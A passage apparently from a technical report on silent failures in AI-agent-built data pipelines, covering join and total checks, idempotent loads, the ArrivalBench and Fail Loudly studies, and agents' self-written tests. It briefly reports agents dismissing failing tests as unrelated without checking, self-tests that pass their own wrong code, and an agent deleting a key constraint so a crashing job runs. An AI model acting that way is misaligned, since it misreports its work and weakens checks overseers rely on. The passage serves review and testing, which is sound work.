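A reviewer should check how the agent wrote this query. A common alternative selects the orders whose `customer_id` is `NOT IN` the list of customers. It would return no rows here, because comparing the guest's null with the list gives neither true nor false. If the customers table contained a null identifier, that version would return no rows, whatever the orders table contained.

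In pandas, `indicator=True` labels each row of a merge by whether it came from the left table, the right table or both. This check requires an outer join because an inner join discards the unmatched rows.

**Row growth.** Zanoli and colleagues advise agents to check for unexpected changes in the row count after a join. This check needs an exact expected count. If each key should match at most one row in the right table, a left join should return as many rows as the left table has, and an inner join should return that number minus the unmatched left rows. In the example with the canceling errors, the inner join should have returned 4 − 1 = 3 rows but returned 4, so it fails this check even though it passed the plain comparison of row counts.

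This check also catches a fan-out that the uniqueness test can miss. Suppose a price list has one row per product and month. Each product and month pair appears only once, so the list passes the uniqueness test. If the code joins on the product alone, each sale matches every month's price, and the output may have twelve times as many rows as it should.

**Control totals.** The amount in the source should equal the amount in the output plus everything the pipeline removed on purpose or failed to match. With 100 unmatched, the output for the four orders should have totaled 425, not 525. The reviewer should then repeat the comparison by group, using a column that both sides have, such as the order date. Averages and percentages can't be added up, so the reviewer has to compare the sums and counts used to calculate them.

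A table can be wrong even when its group totals match. One task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of large-scale company data work, asked for the table behind a dashboard on 11 marketing campaigns, with members' response periods separated from those of other customers. Seven runs published the right rows and got every offer's contribution within $2.30 of the correct figure, on totals of up to $327,727, but failed because they put some periods on the wrong side of the membership split. Only GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra got the table right, each at its extra-high effort setting, and all three failed at lower ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

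Checking totals by membership would expose this mistake only if the comparison figure came from a different source. If the reviewer's query used the same wrong rule as the agent's code to determine membership, the two totals would agree.

To trace rows by hand, the reviewer picks some rows from the source, works out from the business rules where each should end up, and looks for it in the output. The reviewer then picks some figures in the output and traces them back to the source. In the marketing task, 24 of the failed runs had determined membership from contract dates. Tracing a customer whose billing record disagreed with the contract could have exposed this.

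The sample should include awkward cases, such as an order with no customer, a cancelled order, a sale on the last day of the month, and the largest amount in the file. If the report names a single winner, the sample should also include a tie. Zanoli and colleagues found that agents often sorted the rows and kept only the first, which picks an arbitrary winner when two rows tie.

A few random rows are not enough to find a rare fault. If 1% of the rows are wrong, a random sample of 20 misses all of them about 82% of the time, and a reviewer would need about 300 rows for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

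## Running the pipeline again on late and repeated data

A pipeline can pass every check on its joins and totals on the first day and still write wrong figures on the second. Every hour or every night, a scheduled job takes the batch of rows that have arrived since the last run and adds them to tables it built earlier. Some of those rows may be weeks old, and some may already be in the tables.

### Why rows arrive late, twice or out of order

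Duplicates often arise when a sender gets no reply. According to the documentation for Apache Kafka, a widely used system for passing records between programs, a program that hits a network error after sending a record can't determine whether Kafka stored it. Kafka may end up with two copies if the program resends the record, or none if it doesn't. Kafka has an option that recognizes resent records by a sequence number, but this doesn't stop the program that reads the records from processing one twice.

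That program reads the records and must periodically save its place so that it can continue after a crash. If it crashes after processing some records but before saving its place, it processes them again when it restarts. If it saves its place before processing the records, a crash can make it skip some instead. By default, Kafka guarantees at-least-once delivery, which means no record is lost but some may arrive more than once.

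Pipelines on a managed platform can still store duplicate records. According to Databricks' *processing guarantees*, the platform tracks which files and positions it has read, but if a source sends the same record twice, the platform writes both copies and leaves it to the user to remove the duplicate.

Rows arrive late when a device has been offline. In Google's chapter *Data Processing Pipelines*, Igor Maravić describes how Spotify collects the events that determine artists' royalties. A phone without a connection can hold its events for up to 30 days before sending them. Spotify files each event under the hour its servers received it, so a song played in June may count toward July. A pipeline that files events by when they happened has to correct June's count when late events arrive.

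Rows can also arrive out of order. If a shop's system sends "paid" and then "refunded" for the same order, and the first message has to be resent, "refunded" may arrive first. Finally, a backfill, which reloads data from a past period after a bug or an outage, often mixes rows the pipeline already has with rows it never received.

### What makes a load idempotent

A load is idempotent if loading the same data any number of times gives the same final table. Google recommends idempotent loads because a failed pipeline has to reprocess some of its data. The simplest loading code, which appends every row it receives, isn't idempotent. Apache Airflow schedules and retries pipeline jobs, and its *Best Practices* advises replacing plain inserts with upserts, which update a row if its key is already in the table and insert it otherwise.

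In the shop example, four ways of writing orders would behave as follows.

| How the code writes orders | The same file arrives again | One of Monday's orders arrives on Tuesday | "Paid" arrives after "refunded" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Append every row | Counts each order twice | Right | Keeps both versions |
| Delete that day's orders, then insert the file | Right | Deletes Monday's other orders | Can bring back "paid" |
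| Upsert on `order_id` | Right | Right | Overwrites "refunded" with "paid" |
| Upsert on `order_id`, unless the stored version is newer | Right | Right | Right |

The second method works if the source always resends the whole day. The third is idempotent when the same file arrives twice in a row, but reloading Monday's file on Wednesday would undo Tuesday's refunds. The fourth needs a column in which the source records when each order changed. The load time can't replace this column, because a row that arrives late always has a recent load time, even if its data is old.

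None of these methods works on a table that holds only daily totals. Once the code has added 120 to Monday's revenue, the table has no record of which order the 120 came from, so the code can't check whether it has already counted that order. The pipeline has to keep the orders as well and recompute the total from them.

A script also needs protection against a crash halfway through a run. Suppose it stores the new orders and crashes before it updates the totals. On the retry it finds the orders in storage, treats them as done and never adds them to the totals. Putting both writes in one transaction prevents this, because the database then keeps either both or neither. Apache Kafka's documentation similarly recommends that a program that reads from Kafka and writes elsewhere store its place in the stream together with its output.

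An agent that loads data itself, instead of writing code for a scheduler to run, can also create duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents whose write had succeeded but whose confirmation was lost. Frontier models told to act exactly once repeated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they first checked whether it had succeeded. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. When every write accepted a key that lets the receiving service recognize a repeat, agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents didn't know when they had written something twice, so finding duplicates requires checking the table rather than asking the agent.

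### How agents' pipelines did on later runs

*ArrivalBench* measures how often pipelines written by agents go wrong under these conditions. Pranay Kothari, a computer scientist at Oxford, had each of eleven models attempt 40 tasks five times each. Some tasks required writing a new pipeline, and others required changing or repairing an existing one.

The agents wrote scripts for DuckDB, the database Moffatt used for the river data. According to the prompt, the script would run once per batch, and the database would persist between runs. The script would receive only the current batch, so it had to store any history it needed. The prompt did not mention late or repeated data. An agent had up to three attempts to pass a snapshot test, which runs the pipeline once on fixed data and compares the result with a known answer. After a failed attempt, the agent received the error message or a few of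 the rows that differed.

When the agent had finished, Kothari ran its script again under several delivery schedules. A schedule is a way of dividing the same records into batches. Two schedules were harmless, with all the records in one batch or in several batches in the right order. Each of the others introduced one delivery fault:

- some records arrive late;
- updates to the same item arrive out of order;
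- some records arrive twice;
- the script crashes partway and runs again;
- a backfill resends old records and releases some that the schedule had held back;
- a new column appears in the data.

The script passed only if it satisfied one rule under every schedule:

final table after all batches = table recomputed from the complete log

The log lists every record once. The right-hand side is the same for every schedule, so a script that gets the single batch right and another schedule wrong has mishandled the delivery. The new column appeared in only two of the 40 tasks and never caused a silent failure, because a script stops with an error if it names a column that isn't in the table yet.

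In the next table, a pipeline counts as silently wrong if it passed the snapshot test, never crashed, and produced a wrong output table under at least one faulty schedule. The last two columns each cover a group of faults and show how often each model's pipelines passed the fault they handled worst in that group. "Repeated" covers duplicates, crashes with a retry, and backfills.

| Model | Passed the snapshot test | Silently wrong, of those that never crashed | Worst pass rate, late or out of order | Worst pass rate, repeated |
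| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% | 98.7% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 45.3% | 96.3% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% | 98.9% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 85.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 50.2% |
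| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5% | 54.7% | 96.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% | 34.3% | 33.4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Ten of the eleven models score nearly the same on the snapshot test, so that column alone gives no reason to prefer Opus 5 to Haiku 4.5. The third column separates the models, but it can't rank them precisely because the margins of error are wide with 40 tasks. They run from 1.5% to 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 8.5% to 26.4% for Opus 5. The six models between 45% and 55% are too close to rank.

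Every model did worse on repeated data than on late or out-of-order data, although the two were almost equal for Codestral. Pipelines written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 never failed on late or out-of-order data, and most of Opus 5's failures came from one fault, the crash with a retry. A snapshot test can't detect any of these failures because it loads clean data once, with no earlier data already loaded.

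Some pipelines from the models at the bottom of the table failed even when the data arrived in several batches, in order and without repeats. Of the pipelines that had passed the snapshot test, only 60.8% of Codestral's and 68.2% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's produced the right output table on this schedule. Leaving out the pipelines that failed it lowers Codestral's silent failure rate to about 70% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's to about 58%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 stay the same.

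Scripts that needed repairs failed more often under the faulty schedules, but they came mostly from harder tasks, which explains most of the difference. Of the scripts that passed the snapshot test only after a repair, 69.5% failed at least one fault, silently or by crashing, compared with 47.7% of those that passed at once. When Kothari compared scripts by the same model for the same task, the difference shrank to 0.2 percentage points. Another way of adjusting for difficulty put it at 5 points, so the repairs may have done a little harm, perhaps because an agent's loop repairs only what visibly breaks.

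Kothari also had every model write all its pipelines again from scratch. The rates moved by at most 5.9 points, and the tasks that failed were mostly the same. Haiku 4.5 failed all 22 tasks it had failed the first time.

### Duplicates inside one batch

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the following code to store new sales. It looks careful, and it does protect against some duplicates.

```sql
INSERT INTO sales_history
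SELECT b.event_id, b.ts_event, b.store_id, b.amount
FROM sales_batch b
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM sales_history h
  WHERE h.event_id = b.event_id);
```

The query inserts each sale in the batch only if its `event_id` is not already in the stored history. The test data had three sales totaling 425, one of them for 250.

| How the sales arrive | Rows stored | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each once, in one batch | 3 | 425 |
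| One of them again in a later batch | 3 | 425 |
| One of them twice in the same batch | 4 | 675 |

In the second case, the sale is already in the history when its copy arrives, so the query skips the copy. In the third case, the database compares both copies with the history as it was before the insert began. Neither copy is in that history, so both pass the condition and the database stores both. Revenue is 59% too high, and no error appears.

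The same mistake is easy to make with the MERGE command, which performs upserts. Databricks' *Upsert into a Delta Lake table using merge* warns that an insert-only merge compares new rows with the table but not with each other, and tells users to remove duplicates from the new data first.

One correction adds two lines to the end of the query:

```sql
INSERT INTO sales_history
SELECT b.event_id, b.ts_event, b.store_id, b.amount
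FROM sales_batch b
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM sales_history h
  WHERE h.event_id = b.event_id)
QUALIFY row_number() OVER (
  PARTITION BY b.event_id ORDER BY b._arrival_seq) = 1;
```

The new lines number the copies of each `event_id` in order of arrival and keep only the first. Both copies of the 250 sale still pass the comparison with the history, but the second is numbered 2 and removed. The history then has three rows and the revenue is 425 in all three cases.

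This correction assumes that rows with the same `event_id` are identical copies. If the second row is a corrected version of the first, somebody has to decide which one to keep. The correction also assumes that every row has an identifier. SQL puts all nulls in one group here, so the query would keep only one of the sales without an `event_id` in each batch.

Declaring `event_id` as the primary key of the history table is also worthwhile, because a duplicate that gets past the query then stops the run. According to DuckDB's *INSERT Statement*, adding `ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING` to the insert makes the database skip the row without an error. This is convenient for true copies, but it would also silently discard a different sale that had the same identifier by mistake.

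### What a warning in the prompt changed

Kothari also tested two additions to the prompt on the four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The first warned of five delivery faults (late, out-of-order and duplicate data, a crash with a retry, and a backfill) and stated that the final table must match a recomputation from the complete log. The second was a design instruction that named no faults but told the agent to store each batch in a history table and compute the final table from that history.

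| Model | Added to the prompt | Silently wrong, of those that never crashed | Crashed or missing | Right under every schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 7.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| | Warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Nothing | 16.7% | 5.0% | 79.0% |
| | Warning | 0.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| | Design | 0.0% | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing | 48.2% | 9.0% | 49.0% |
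| | Warning | 10.5% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| | Design | 54.4% | 14.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nothing | 52.2% | 30.5% | 32.5% |
| | Warning | 35.1% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| | Design | 0.0% | 32.0% | 68.0% |

The percentages in a row don't add up to 100 because the silent failure rate leaves out pipelines that crashed. None of Opus 5's pipelines crashed. Its 25 missing results were all refusals, in which Anthropic's service declined the request.

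The warning removed every silent failure that the test could detect in the two strongest models, but with only 40 tasks, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 7.5%. The warning also listed the faults in the grading schedules almost one for one, whereas a user writing such a warning would have to guess which faults will occur.

After the warning, Sonnet 5's silent failure rate fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but most of the silent failures that disappeared had become crashes. Out of 100 pipelines, the number that were silently wrong and never crashed fell from 42 to 7, the number that crashed rose from 9 to 37, and the number that were right under every schedule rose only from 49 to 56. Sonnet usually declared a primary key after the warning but often didn't remove duplicates before inserting, so the database stopped the script when a repeated row arrived. Such key violations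 rose from 17 to 71.

### Why a crash is usually the better outcome

When a duplicate key stops the script, somebody finds out the same day, whereas a wrong revenue figure may go unnoticed until somebody reviews the quarter. If the script writes everything in one transaction, yesterday's table is still there, out of date but correct. Google's engineers state a general rule: "Stale data is almost always better than incorrect data." They reason that wrong data spreads to later tables, which take time to restore.

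Stopping a pipeline when it finds bad data is sometimes the wrong choice. A payroll table that is missing on payday may do more harm than one with a small error. If the pipeline crashes while writing without a transaction, it can leave the table half written. At-least-once delivery routinely produces duplicates, so a pipeline that stops at every duplicate will stop often.

Fixing that last problem can bring the silent failure back. Somebody will ask an agent to fix the recurring crash, and the quickest fix is to delete the primary key. The job then runs but counts the sale twice. The right fix is to remove duplicates before the insert and leave the key in place. A reviewer should treat a deleted key constraint like a weakened test and ask what now catches the duplicates.

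### A partial instruction

The design instruction helped Haiku 4.5 but showed no sign of helping Sonnet 5. It reduced Haiku's observed silent failures to zero without adding many crashes, and more than doubled the share of its pipelines that were right. Sonnet's silent failure rate was 54.4% with the instruction and 48.2% without it. Kothari ran the Sonnet condition with the instruction twice more because the result was surprising, and got 53.2% and 55.5%. The increase over the plain prompt is within the margin of error, so the instruction may not have made Sonnet worse.

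All of Sonnet's silent failures under this instruction involved duplicate delivery, and the faulty sales query above shows why. The instruction asked for "inserting a given event_id only if it is not already present", and Sonnet did exactly that. Kothari had believed the instruction was complete, but it covers only duplicates of stored rows, not duplicates that arrive together.

Of the 200 scripts Sonnet wrote from the same prompt, 67 had some protection against duplicates within a batch, such as a primary key. On duplicate delivery, 40.3% of these crashed and none failed silently. None of the other 133 crashed, but 72.2% failed silently. Kothari looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the scripts may have differed in other ways. However, protected scripts also failed silently less often in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and prompt that had enough scripts to compare,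 and the other was roughly a tie.

A likely explanation is that Sonnet sometimes left out a key it would otherwise have added, because the instruction already seemed to handle duplicates. If so, a prompt that prescribes a step should also state the intended result, for example that the final table must be the same however many times a row arrives. No model received both the warning and the design instruction, so it isn't known whether the two together would have produced correct tables in the cases where Sonnet's pipelines crashed.

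### How far these results carry over

Kothari designed the tasks to expose delivery faults, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often ordinary pipelines fail. One person wrote or approved all 40 tasks and their answers, and no one else has reviewed them. The logs are synthetic. Everything ran on DuckDB, whose SQL may make sorting by time easier to write than a safe upsert. All the reference solutions also remove duplicates the same way, so all 40 tests of repeated data may be checking the same technique.

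The prompt told the agents that the test would load the complete log as a single batch, which may also have affected the results by encouraging them to write for that case. Kothari argues that real requests seldom mention repeated data either. But a company's coding standards might, and an agent that reads them would be more like the models that received the warning.

The rule is also stricter than some businesses want, because it requires a pipeline to include a record however late it arrives. Some pipelines deliberately ignore records that arrive after a cutoff. For example, a company that has closed its accounts for June may not want the June figure to change. Somebody then has to state the cutoff as part of the rule.

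Kothari gave five of the tasks to four working data engineers to see whether the ordering faults were simply easier. The engineers returned 19 pipelines, and their pattern of failures differed from the models'.

| Delivery fault | Engineers' pipelines that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Late data | 3 of 7 |
| Out-of-order updates | 3 of 7 |
| Duplicates | 6 of 9 |
| Crash and retry | 6 of 9 |
| Backfill | 5 of 9 |

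The models did worse on repeated data, while the engineers did worse on late and out-of-order data. This suggests that the ordering faults aren't trivial, but the sample is far too small to be conclusive. The engineers also worked under different conditions, unpaid and without the repair loop, and only 68.4% of their pipelines passed the snapshot test. Of the pipelines that passed and never crashed, 57.1% were silently wrong, which is within the models' range of 0–68% on the same tasks.

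### Loading the same batch twice

The cheapest version of the test needs no reference answer. On a copy of the database, run the pipeline on one batch, save the output table, deliver the same batch again, run the pipeline a second time, and compare. For a table named `daily_revenue`, this is the comparison in SQL:

```sql
-- after the first run
CREATE TABLE first_run AS SELECT * FROM daily_revenue;

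-- after the second run on the same batch
(SELECT * FROM first_run EXCEPT ALL SELECT * FROM daily_revenue)
UNION ALL
(SELECT * FROM daily_revenue EXCEPT ALL SELECT * FROM first_run);
```

The last query should return no rows. Comparing row counts isn't enough, because code that adds each batch to a running total doubles the revenue without adding a row. The query uses EXCEPT ALL because plain EXCEPT ignores how many times a row occurs and would miss duplicated rows. If the table records when each row was loaded, the comparison has to leave that column out.

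A test that delivers the same rows twice should use a new file name for the second delivery. Many pipelines keep a list of the files they have read and skip any file already on it. Such a pipeline passes if the test resends the same file, but may still count rows twice when a source sends them again in another file. The output should also include a figure that duplicates would change, such as a sum or a count.

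Sonnet's faulty sales query would pass this test, since by the second run every sale is in the history. A second variation catches the fault by duplicating one row within the batch, loading that batch into a fresh copy of the database, and comparing the result with that of the original batch. The revenue would be 675 instead of 425. A third variation splits the batch in two and loads the later half first, which exposes code that lets an old update overwrite a newer one.

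Repeating or reordering the data does not reveal a mistake that the pipeline makes on every run, such as the inner join that drops order 1003. But the test takes little compute. Kothari's full set of schedules, which runs each pipeline seven or eight times, took about 1.2 seconds per pipeline on a single processor core and made no calls to a model.

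## Automatic checks while the agent works

An agent fixes whatever produces an error message, so one way to catch silent failures is to make more wrong operations produce error messages. Software between the agent and its data can record the rows and values at each step and compare the agent's next operation with those records. If they conflict, the software can block the operation or send the agent a message before any later table depends on the result.

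### How the Fail Loudly runtime works

Yan and colleagues built the Fail Loudly runtime on this idea. The agent works through eight types of operation, which include loading a table, inspecting a column, running an SQL query, running Python code and submitting an answer. A query goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits the SQL, the names of the input tables and a name for the output table.
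2. The runtime looks up its records on the inputs. It recorded each table's columns and row count when the agent loaded the table, and a column's values, range and share of nulls if the agent inspected that column.
3. It applies every check for which it has enough evidence and skips the rest.
4. If the query fails a check, the runtime refuses to run it and returns the conflict, the recorded values and hints for a revision. Otherwise it runs the query.
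5. It records the columns and row count of the result, so that it can check later queries on the new table.

One of the rules covers the case where an agent joined the two top-five rankings without a key and got a 25-row table. Because the records show that each table has more than one row, the runtime rejects the query until the agent either adds a condition that pairs the rows or states explicitly that it wants every combination. After the rejection, the agent paired the entries by rank.

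The runtime also checks filters. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the two valid values. It does this only after a complete listing of the column's values. A preview of 20 rows might show only "USA" and "Canada" while row 21 contains "United States", and rejecting the filter would then block a correct query. To confirm that a listing is complete, the runtime counts the column's distinct non-null values and checks that the listing contains exactly that many. It doesn't do this for columns with more distinct values than a set limit, so it would miss a misspelled customer name in a long list.

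When a query returns no rows, the runtime checks the filter values and join keys and sends its findings to the agent with the empty table. It lets the agent decide whether to accept the result, because an empty result can be correct. The runtime also relies on the agent to look at results. In the case where an inner join had dropped a whole year, the agent found the gap by inspecting the output, and the runtime's record of that inspection guided the repair.

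### What the runtime prevented

Yan and colleagues compared the runtime with DS-STAR, the agent whose failures they had audited, on the same 1,054 tasks. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | DS-STAR | Fail Loudly runtime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent failures | 405 | 289 |
| Nothing delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent failures, of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
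| Wrong scope or selection, of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The runtime delivered more results as well as reducing silent failures, so the reduction did not come from withholding answers. Even with the checks, it averaged 89 seconds per task on KramaBench, compared with 307 for DS-STAR, and its model calls cost a third as much.

The two systems differ in more than their checks, because the runtime also searches the source files before the analysis starts and gives the agent relevant excerpts with their locations. Yan and colleagues therefore removed one part at a time. Silent failures rose from 289 to 377 without the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, and to 409 without the excerpts, slightly more than DS-STAR had. So showing the agent the right data at the start mattered at least as much as checking its operations. The exact counts deserve some caution because the researchers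 classified their own system's failures, and only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Why wrong selections get through

Silent failures fell by 116, and most of the drop was in transformation errors. Converting the percentages back into counts gives about 82 fewer transformation errors but only about 10 fewer errors of scope or selection, which make up more than half of the silent failures that remain.

A bad transformation usually has effects that automatic checks can measure at runtime. For example, a join without a key multiplies rows, and a join on mismatched keys returns none. Wrong selections are harder to detect because they often conflict only with the user's request. If the agent misreads "last quarter", the dates it filters for still exist in the column, the query returns a sensible number of rows, and every check passes.

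The runtime can catch a wrong selection if the chosen value doesn't exist, as with "United States", but not if the column contains both "USA" and "United States" and the agent filters for only one. For mistakes the runtime can't catch, giving the model better information seems more promising than adding checks, since most of the wrong filters in Necula's test disappeared once the model had a card explaining the dataset's codes.

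### Trial runs and fixed limits

Khurana's ADP-MA system, built at IBM, uses simpler rules. While the system tests new code on increasingly large samples of the data, a monitor compares each step's output with fixed limits. The monitor makes no model calls, so it costs almost nothing to run and can't repeat the model's errors.

| What the monitor measures | Warning | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
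| Share of rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Growth in rows | Fivefold | No limit set |
| Rise in the share of nulls | 20 percentage points | No limit set |

In one task, the system had to average an index of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no header line, so the pandas function that read them used the first measurement in each file as column names, as it does by default. The code then merged the tables on the wrong columns, and pandas raised no error. In the trial on 100 rows, the merged table was 260 times too large, and the share of nulls in the key column had risen by 45 percentage points.

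The monitor flagged the growth and the nulls. A second component labeled the problem a merge error and added a hint about astronomy files. The model then rewrote the step to supply the column names and align the dates, and the new code passed.

The limits are too loose to catch most of the errors in the shop example. The inner join that lost order 1003 dropped 25% of the rows, which is below the warning level. A customer listed twice would double that customer's orders, well short of fivefold growth. The limits can also raise false alarms. A correct filter that keeps one month of a year's orders removes about 92% of the rows, which counts as critical. Checking each join against an exact expected row count avoids both problems. ADP-MA does something similar by giving each step a contract that can require the row count to stay the same, but a model writes the contract and may set the wrong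 requirement.

The trials on small samples will also usually miss rare faults. They are better at finding crashes and large errors before the code runs on the full data.

With DeepSeek-3.2, ADP-MA ran all 105 KramaBench tasks without crashing but passed only 41% of them. Khurana does not report how many of the failing answers the monitor had flagged. Across the benchmark, 18 failures came from placeholder values such as 9999.99, which change neither the row count nor the share of nulls. Khurana eliminated these failures by adding cleanup code for such values to the template that the model fills in.

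Khurana also switched off parts of the system on 100 database questions, again with DeepSeek.

| Version | Questions passed |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 61% |
| No review of the plan by a model | 68% |
| No retries | 59% |
| Neither | 64% |

The plan review made results worse, apparently because it flagged unlikely problems and prompted unnecessary changes to simple queries. The effect of retries is too small to interpret, since three runs of the same set-up gave 60%, 60% and 64%. None of these versions tests the monitor, which stayed on throughout, or the growing samples, which were off because the tables had only 10 to 50 rows. The support for the monitor is therefore the geomagnetic case and the general argument that counting rows takes little compute. DeepSeek has since released stronger models.

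### Checking the age and source of a value

Checks on row counts and null rates don't catch a price that was correct four months ago but is now out of date. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) tested a gate for this kind of error. An agent had to decide how much stock to order, and the best quantity depended on the unit price. Besanson planted defects in the records and compared the cost of each order with that of the order the same agent placed when given correct data.

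The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. When the defect was visible only in a record's metadata, such as its date or version, Haiku placed a materially wrong order 60% of the time and Fable 62%. None of the models flagged a data problem. Besanson concludes that using a stronger model does not solve the problem. That is true here but unsurprising, because the models saw the price without its date.

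Before an order goes out, the gate applies fixed rules to check the record's age, source, version and required fields, and whether other sources agree with it. If a record fails, the gate can block the order, refer it to a person, or replace the value with one from a store of approved values, but it never changes the source. Besanson compared the gate with a checker that was given only the record's contents.

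| Planted defect | Contents-only checker | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-date price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed table structure | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Record replaced by a newer version | 100% | 100% |
| Sources that contradict each other | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate supplier with conflicting terms | 0% | 0% |
| Changed unit | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 0% | 0% |

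The gate caught everything its rules covered and nothing else. For out-of-date prices, it reduced the average loss from $134 to about zero, although the margin of error on the $134 runs from a gain of $32 to a loss of $305. Across all defects, it recovered −4% of the loss, so it saved no money overall. Changed units made up 83% of the loss that a perfect gate could have recovered, and the gate had no rule for units. Without that defect, it would have recovered 62%. A gate's value depends on whether its rules cover the expensive mistakes, and the number of defect types it catches is a poor guide to that.

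The gate needs no model calls, but someone has to maintain the dates, version labels and approved values. When Besanson degraded the metadata, detection of the covered defects fell from 83% to 67%. Besanson lists delay per order as a measure but reports no figure. The gate never blocked a correct record, but neither did any of the alternatives, so the test was probably too easy to show how often strict rules would block good data.

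### Tests written by the agent itself

The agent can also write its own tests. Moffatt's agent did, and it passed 26 of them even though most of the stations were missing. The best measurements of such tests come from software and command-line tasks rather than data pipelines.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write tests from the description of a software change. They ran each model's tests on correct code by human developers and on wrong code that the same model had written for the same request.

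| Model | Test suites that passed the correct code | Test suites that failed the model's own wrong code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

Good tests would score near 100% in both columns. Fable's tests let most of its own mistakes through, and the other models' tests rejected most of the correct code. The last column is imprecise because it covers only 7 to 20 projects per model. For Fable, the margin of error runs from 1% to 29%.

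In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026), ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extended software features in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% also passed the researchers' hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so the agent's own tests barely predicted the hidden test results. Failing tests didn't help much either. In 367 stages the agent stopped with a test still failing, and in 321 of those it called the failure unrelated or older than its own work. In only 23 of those 321 had it checked this by running the test on the original code. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

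Agents' checks look more useful in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten agents on command-line tasks. The researchers rebuilt each agent's first complete solution, graded it, and compared the grade with the agent's own verdict. When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed them were correct. Agents repaired about half of the errors they caught. Still, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on average between the first complete solution and the last.

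The 51.52% partly reflects how hard the tasks were. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 easier tasks right at the first attempt, and its checks work as well as they did in that study. About 81 right solutions and 4 wrong ones would pass, so about 95% of the passing solutions would be correct, but most error reports would be false alarms.

The problem with these tests seems to be that they expect the wrong results, not that they check too loosely. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared agents' tests with human ones in open-source projects and did not find the expected large gap in strictness. *FeatureArc* examined 239 stages where the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. The most common cause, in 54.4% of them, was wrong logic or a misread specification. Asking for more tests doesn't fix this. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen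 and colleagues in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change how many tasks they solved.

Review by a second model is not a reliable substitute for automatic checks. When Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, but it accepted 77% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong implementations but rejected 58% of the correct ones.

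Mistakes in data pipelines are also hard to catch because the evidence may be in the rows and not in the code. In *Building a better data agent benchmark*, Stancil found while designing tasks that data agents were often good at spotting faults in code but had more trouble when they had to query the data first, for example when a bad value broke a join. Stancil gives no figures for this.

A promising way to check incoming data is to derive tests from the assumptions in the pipeline's code. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) introduces PrismaDV, in which a model lists the code's assumptions about each column, cites the lines responsible, and turns each assumption into a test. In the shop example, the inner join relies on every order having a customer, so a test for this would fail on order 1003. But because the tests are derived from the code, they repeat any misreading in it and can't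 reveal that it answers the wrong question.

Expected values should come from outside the agent, and the message about a failed check should be specific. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 30.0% of its mistakes in one round when Cuadron and Gupta told it only that verification had failed, and 46.4% when they also named the failing tests. When wrongly told that correct code had failed, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra broke it in fewer than 2% of cases, although each false alarm required extra model calls.

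### Measuring the tests with planted faults

A test suite can pass because the pipeline is correct or because the tests can't detect errors. Mutation testing checks whether the tests can detect errors by introducing some on purpose. In the classical method, as described in *Test vs Mutant* (2026), a developer makes a small change to the code, runs the tests, and repeats this with many different changes. The mutation score is the share of changes that make at least one test fail. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes mutation testing as especially important when a single agent writes the code and the tests and then judges the result.

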